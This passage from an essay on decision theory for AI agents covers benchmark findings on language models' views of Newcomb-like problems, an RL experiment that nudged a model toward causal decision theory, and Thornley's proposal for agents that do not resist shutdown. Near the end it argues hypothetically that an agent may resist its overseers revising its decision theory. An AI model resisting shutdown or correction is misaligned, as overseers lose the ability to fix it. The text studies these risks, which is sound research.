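According to Oesterheld, a designer who prefers to leave decision theory to the overseer should have the overseer score the agent's acts before seeing their results. This makes the scores less accurate, and the agent may learn more slowly. If the overseer considers both the act and its results, the designer has to make the agent's decision theory match the overseer's.

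### What language models say and what they do

Language models are trained on human writing before any reinforcement learning begins, and that writing includes arguments about Newcomb's problem. To study how models respond to such problems, Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues (2024) wrote the multiple-choice questions in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. *Capability* questions have answers that all decision theorists accept, such as what EDT recommends in a given case. *Attitude* questions ask what one should do when the theories disagree. The researchers found that attitudes varied a good deal between the models of the time, and that more capable models leaned more towards EDT.

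The dataset is now a benchmark called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, it contains 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions, and random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, which leaves models little room to improve on that part of the test.

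In 2026 the benchmark's makers again found that more capable models tended to reject CDT's answers more often. The correlation between capability score and this tendency was about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It was 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. They don't know the cause. Better reasoning may reveal a flaw in CDT, but newer models may also have been trained on more text from forums where one-boxing is popular, or on answers from other models trained on such text.

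A model that rejects CDT may favor FDT or UDT rather than EDT, and most DTBench attitude questions can't distinguish EDT from those two. When researchers asked more directly which decision theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT 100 times out of 100. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal survey, similarly found that the models would take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion case, as FDT recommends. Its author suggests that the models may be repeating the views of people who write about decision theory online.

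These stated views also depend on how the question is worded. In another person's tests, Fable 5 took both boxes when asked normally, but one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think. So it may have been reporting the opinion of experts in the first case and of some other group in the second.

A model's stated view may also differ from its behavior, and training can change both. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI. The researchers gave it 32 stories in which it had to choose without knowing what a copy of itself would do. In one story, two stallholders at a fair must each hold their price or slash it. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated by holding, and 0 if both defected by slashing. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. Early in training,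 the model noticed that slashing was better whatever the other stallholder did, then reasoned that its copy would make the same choice, and after much wavering held its price.

For each story, the researchers collected 16 answers at a time and scored each one by its average points against the other 15. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The scores work out as follows:

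| Answers that cooperate | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In every mixed group, defecting scores above the average, so training favours it. As defection becomes more common, the average score falls from 1 to 0. Similarly, the learner moved towards taking both boxes while its reward fell from 10 to 5.

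Training also changed the model's answers to abstract questions. After 70 rounds, it was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct decision theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, while 2 changed the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with one's twin, the model said yes 18 times out of 20, though it had never said so before training. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same situation, it still said no every time. The model seems to have acquired a leaning towards CDT that a question's wording could override, rather than a settled theory.

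The researchers say this demonstrates that the effect is possible. They kept the stories simple to make the effect easy to produce, and they think companies are very unlikely to train their products on anything so close to a prisoner's dilemma with a twin. However, companies may train models on many more multi-agent situations, where the pressure towards CDT would be weaker and less consistent. Multi-agent training of this kind is also unlikely to have caused the trend away from CDT, since in the experiment it pushed the model towards CDT.

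A company can't work out which attitudes to aim for just by measuring a model's attitudes. Cooper and colleagues worked with Anthropic but take no position on which decision theory a model should follow. They treat the capability questions as a test of careful reasoning in areas where experiments can't help, and they leave the attitude questions out of their index.

### Agents that depart from expected utility on purpose

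If a decision theory is a tool, a designer might also choose one that violates the expected utility axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes such a proposal in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). He wants agents that pursue goals well but won't try to stop people from shutting them down. Such agents are hard to design because an agent can usually achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running.

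Making an agent indifferent between running and being shut down is not enough to keep it from resisting shutdown, because a small gain from running longer breaks the indifference. Suppose an agent prefers more coins to fewer and is indifferent between shutting down at noon with 3 coins and in the evening with 3 coins. It must then prefer the evening with 4 coins to noon with 3, which gives it a reason to stop people from switching it off at noon.

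Thornley instead gives up the completeness axiom, so that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. His agent prefers more coins to fewer when it will run for the same length of time. It has no preference between runs of different lengths, even if extra coins are added to one of them. Paying a coin to block the off switch would leave it with one coin fewer however long it ran. Because it prefers more coins when the run length is the same, it doesn't pay.

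Thornley and colleagues tested a way of training such agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button that delayed shutdown. The agents played each grid many times, and the reward for a run shrank with each earlier run of the same length. If each repeat cut the reward by 10%, then after three short runs, a fourth would earn only 0.9³ = 0.729 of its full reward. Agents also earned more for collecting a larger share of the coins available in a run of that length. Agents trained this way learned to vary the length of their runs and to collect coins effectively at each length, whereas agents with an ordinary reward kept choosing the same length.

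These agents were very simple. Varied choices also don't prove that an agent lacks a preference, since an indifferent agent might vary its choices too. A better test is whether adding coins to one side changes how often the agent chooses it.

The main theoretical objection is that capable agents won't keep such gaps in their preferences. One version uses a money pump. An agent with 3 coins and an evening shutdown might swap this for noon with 3 coins, since it has no preference between them, and then swap that for the evening with 2 coins, losing a coin for nothing. But it can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales concludes that the argument that advanced AI must act as if it maximizes expected utility to avoid exploitation fails. Like the investor who had no precise probabilities, an agent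 can avoid sure losses in more than one way.

John Wentworth and David Lorell give a version of the objection that doesn't need an exploiter in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They argue that agents with incomplete preferences can gain, by their own standards, if they commit themselves to policies that fill the gaps. Suppose an agent is equally likely to face either of these situations:

| | Coins if it shuts down at noon | Coins if it runs until evening |
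|---|---|---|
| First situation | 1 | 3 |
| Second situation | 3 | 1 |

If the agent picks at random in both situations, it shuts down at noon half the time, and it averages 2 coins whether it stops at noon or in the evening. If it instead decides in advance to run until evening in the first situation and stop at noon in the second, it still shuts down at noon half the time, but it gets 3 coins whether it stops at noon or in the evening. The agent therefore prefers this plan, but an agent that follows it will keep running whenever running pays more, which Thornley wanted to avoid.

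Bales's conclusion doesn't answer this, because the agent's reason for adopting the plan would be to gain coins, not to avoid being cheated. Whether it would adopt the plan depends on its decision theory. An agent that judges each choice from its current situation never compares the two policies, so its gaps can remain. An updateless agent compares them and will fill the gaps without needing any way to bind itself. Designing an agent to do well against predictors may therefore undermine Thornley's safeguard.

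### Whether the agent may revise its theory

Nobody knows which decision theory is best, so a designer may hesitate to make one permanent. If she locks in CDT, the agent will keep buying boxes from the seller even after it has worked out why it is losing money. It may also be hard to keep an agent's decision theory fixed. Seventy rounds of training on stories about things such as market stalls changed Kimi's opinion of CDT, though nobody had tried to change it directly.

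A designer could instead let the agent revise its own theory, an option Oesterheld mentions. But the agent has to judge each revision by the theory it already has. A CDT agent will adopt Son-of-CDT, which ignores any copies or predictions made before the change. If the designer makes a thousand copies of a CDT agent and leaves the revision to them, they will refuse to cooperate with one another, although she could have made them cooperate by adding one line of code before copying. So even if she accepts CDT herself, she should not leave this revision to the agent. A UDT agent, by contrast, will rarely see a reason to change its theory, so any mistake in the prior beliefs she gave it may keep shaping its choices long after the evidence has shown them to be wrong.

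An agent that revised its theory in response to arguments might escape these limits, but it would also be open to manipulation. Current models give different answers about CDT depending on whether the question mentions philosophers or LessWrong. If an agent's actual choices changed as easily, anyone who could talk to it could try to persuade it to adopt a theory that made it easier to exploit.

The designer could also reserve the power to revise the agent's decision theory for herself or an overseer. Christiano saw this as an advantage of agents that seek approval for their acts, because people could change how such an agent decides by changing how they judge it. The agent then depends on the overseer's understanding of decision theory, which may be no better than its own. It may also have a reason to resist revision. A UDT agent that learns that its overseers plan to turn it into a CDT agent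 can expect to win less from predictors afterwards, so by its own standard it should try to prevent the change. Thornley's proposal doesn't cover this case, since it removes only preferences about how long the agent runs. To make the agent accept the change, the designer would also have to remove its preferences about which theory it will use, and it would then have no reason of its own to correct a bad theory.
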